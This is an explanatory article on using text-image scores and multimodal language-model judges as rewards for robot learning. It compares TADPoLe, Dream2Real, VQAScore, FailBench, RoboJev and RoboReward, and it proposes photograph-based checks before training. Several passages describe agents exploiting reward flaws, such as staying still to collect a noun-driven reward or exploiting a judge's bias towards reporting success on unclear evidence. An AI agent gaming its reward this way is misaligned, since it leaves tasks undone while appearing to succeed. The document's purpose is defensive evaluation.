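On average, agents did worse with the text reward added than with the success signal alone. TADPoLe lowered performance much less than CLIP did, and it helped agents open the door, which they never learned to do with the other two rewards. Luo and colleagues report 50.6% for TADPoLe in their main comparison, but that figure excludes the peg and shelf tasks, which no method solved.

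At most, the experiment tests whether the text reward helps an agent find a goal that the simulator detects. It cannot show that the prompt's score identifies completed tasks, because the simulator supplied that information.

Four of the prompts, those for the mug, the ball, the peg and the object on the shelf, describe where one object should be relative to another. TADPoLe averaged 11% success on these, against 15% for the success signal alone. The objects could not swap places as the cubes can, because the arm cannot put the net into the ball or the shelf onto the object. Even a high success rate would therefore have been weak evidence that the reward is sensitive to word order.

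Luo and colleagues warn that the reward may depend more on the noun in the prompt than on the goal. If so, the agent could earn the reward by staying still, since a drawer, for example, is in view whether it is open or closed.

Other work derives rewards from generative models without a text prompt. VIPER uses the probability that a video prediction model assigns to the agent's video, and *Diffusion Reward* trains a video diffusion model on expert demonstrations. Both can reward the right arrangement, but they need training videos of the task that show it.

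### The same objects in different places

*Dream2Real* (Kapelyukh, Ren et al., 2023) came closer to testing arrangement. Its robot scans a scene, builds a 3D model of it and renders images with one object moved to many possible positions. It discards positions where the object would collide with something or float in the air. CLIP then scores each image against a goal caption, and the robot moves the object to the position with the highest score. Using a score as a reward involves the same comparison of many scenes against one fixed caption.

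To correct for how the image looks, they divided the score by the similarity between the image and a neutral caption. For "an apple inside a bowl", the neutral caption was "an apple and a bowl". On five tasks with fruit, cookies and containers, with seven attempts each, the highest-scoring position was correct in 83% of attempts. Without the neutral caption, success fell to 40%. When unrelated objects stayed in the picture, success was 17%, no better than choosing a physically possible position at random. CLIP also completed a triangle or an X of pool balls in nine attempts out of ten.

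This success is consistent with the calculation for ten wrong arrangements, even though the robot searched many more positions. Neighbouring positions get similar scores, so their errors are not independent. An apple can also lie in many places inside a bowl, so the search has many right answers to find.

The method fails when the error is systematic. Given the caption "a fork to the left of a knife", it often put the knife to the left of the fork, which Kapelyukh and colleagues attribute to CLIP treating captions as bags of words. The fork and knife can swap places, as can the cubes, but the reversed arrangement was impossible in the container tasks because a bowl doesn't fit inside an apple.

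*Dream2Real* also compares its method with DALL-E-Bot, which uses a diffusion model to generate a picture of the goal, then matches the real objects to the generated ones. DALL-E-Bot succeeded in 34% of attempts at the container tasks, and often failed because the picture had the wrong number of objects. Nobody seems to have replaced CLIP with a denoising error in *Dream2Real*'s set-up, which would directly test a diffusion reward on wrongly placed objects.

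### Scores from question answering

A matching score can also come from a model that answers questions about images. VQAScore, which *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced, asks such a model whether the image shows what the caption describes and uses the probability of the answer "yes". *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports these group scores on Winoground and EqBen (also written EQBench), where guessing gives about 17%:

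| Question-answering model | Winoground | EqBen |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 28.5 | 38.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0 | 47.9 |

CLIP-FlanT5's image score on Winoground is at least 46%, because every set that passes the group score also passes the image score, compared with 10.2% for the corrected score of Stable Diffusion 2.1. CLIP-FlanT5 is far better at the comparison that a reward needs, although more than half of the sets still fail the group score. One reason may be that its probability of "yes" directly estimates whether the caption fits, while the denoising error depends on everything in the picture.

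### Multimodal language models as judges

More recent systems show a multimodal language model (one that processes images as well as text) a recording of a robot's attempt and ask whether it succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Its metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 77%, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 75% and GPT-4o at 69%.

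Accuracy depended mainly on what a judge had to detect. The judges were nearly always right when they only had to identify which object had moved. They did little better than guessing when success depended on contact, and none exceeded 60% on contact-heavy assembly tasks. This suggests a judge could detect that the red cube has moved to the blue one, but might not distinguish whether it is resting on the blue cube or held just above it.

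When the evidence was unclear, the judges tended to report success. An agent can exploit this bias, because an unclear view of a failed attempt can earn the reward. Longer reasoning did not reduce the bias. Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome raised the best judge's accuracy by about two points. This fits Fathi and colleagues' finding that large objects and backgrounds can sway a score.

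Some of the failed attempts in *FailBench* come from edited demonstrations in which the arm acts on the wrong object or leaves an object in the wrong place. These resemble cases where the right objects are wrongly arranged, but the overall scores combine them with many other kinds of failure. *Guardian* (2025) presents a specialised failure detector and shows cases where it missed that an object was upside down or misjudged which of several items was higher.

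The newest results are better, but accuracy depends on the robot. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on about 52,600 recorded attempts. The model receives ten frames from the main camera and the final frames from any other cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 attempts by a type of robot in its training data. It was 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot training data, slightly below the 79.4% of the model before fine-tuning. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the 268 attempts with only four frames, although it had also supplied some of RoboJev's training labels.

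The calculation for the ten wrong arrangements applies to judges too. If a judge accepts each wrong arrangement with probability 23%, as Gemini 3 Flash would if it made both kinds of mistake equally often, it has a 93% chance of accepting at least one of ten. At RoboJev's 4.8%, the chance is 39%. Both figures assume independent errors, and Gemini's would be higher if Gemini shares the bias towards reporting success.

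*RoboJev* does not train robots with its judge as a reward. *RoboReward* (2026) does, and it adds near-miss failures to the training data by pairing recordings with new instructions. On a real robot, rewards from its 8-billion-parameter model led to higher task success than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but lower than rewards from a person. RoboReward's model ranked fourth of 22 on the project's own benchmark but seventh of 13 in *FailBench*. A judge's ranking on its developers' benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with a new camera and task.

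Judging once per episode also takes much less time than judging every step. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per attempt, so judging every step of a 2-million-step training run would take six days, while judging only the end of each 300-step episode would take about half an hour. But an agent judged only at the end gets no reward for partial progress.

### Checks before training

A designer who wants to use a prompt as a reward can test it before any training, with photographs from the camera that the robot will use. For the cubes, the test could go as follows:

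1. Build the finished stack and ten wrong arrangements, such as the reversed stack, the cubes side by side, the red cube held just above the blue one, and the red cube behind the blue one so that it appears to be on top. Photograph all eleven, then repeat with different lighting, positions and gripper poses.
2. Ask a person to identify the finished scene from the photographs alone. In *RoboJev*, 65 of 200 videos from public collections had no clear outcome for the person labelling them. If a person can't tell, the camera needs to move.
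3. Score all the photographs with the goal caption, subtracting the unconditional error. Repeat with new noise draws until the ranking is stable, and compare the result with the difference D, a CLIP model and a question-answering model.
4. Count the sets in which the finished scene scores higher than all ten wrong ones.

Counting whole sets is better than counting pairs because it directly measures the chance of a mistake among ten arrangements, without assuming that errors are independent. If errors are independent, the score must be right on about 99.5% of pairs to keep that chance below 5%. When counting whole sets, 59 sets without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence that the score passes at least 95% of such sets. This test takes 649 photographs and is a reasonable pass mark for a task where failures do little harm, but a task where failures are serious needs a stricter one.

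Photographs taken in advance cannot include every arrangement that an agent will find. During training, a person should therefore regularly check whether the task is complete in the scenes with the highest rewards. Any scene where it is incomplete should be added to the test sets, and the score has to pass again before training continues.
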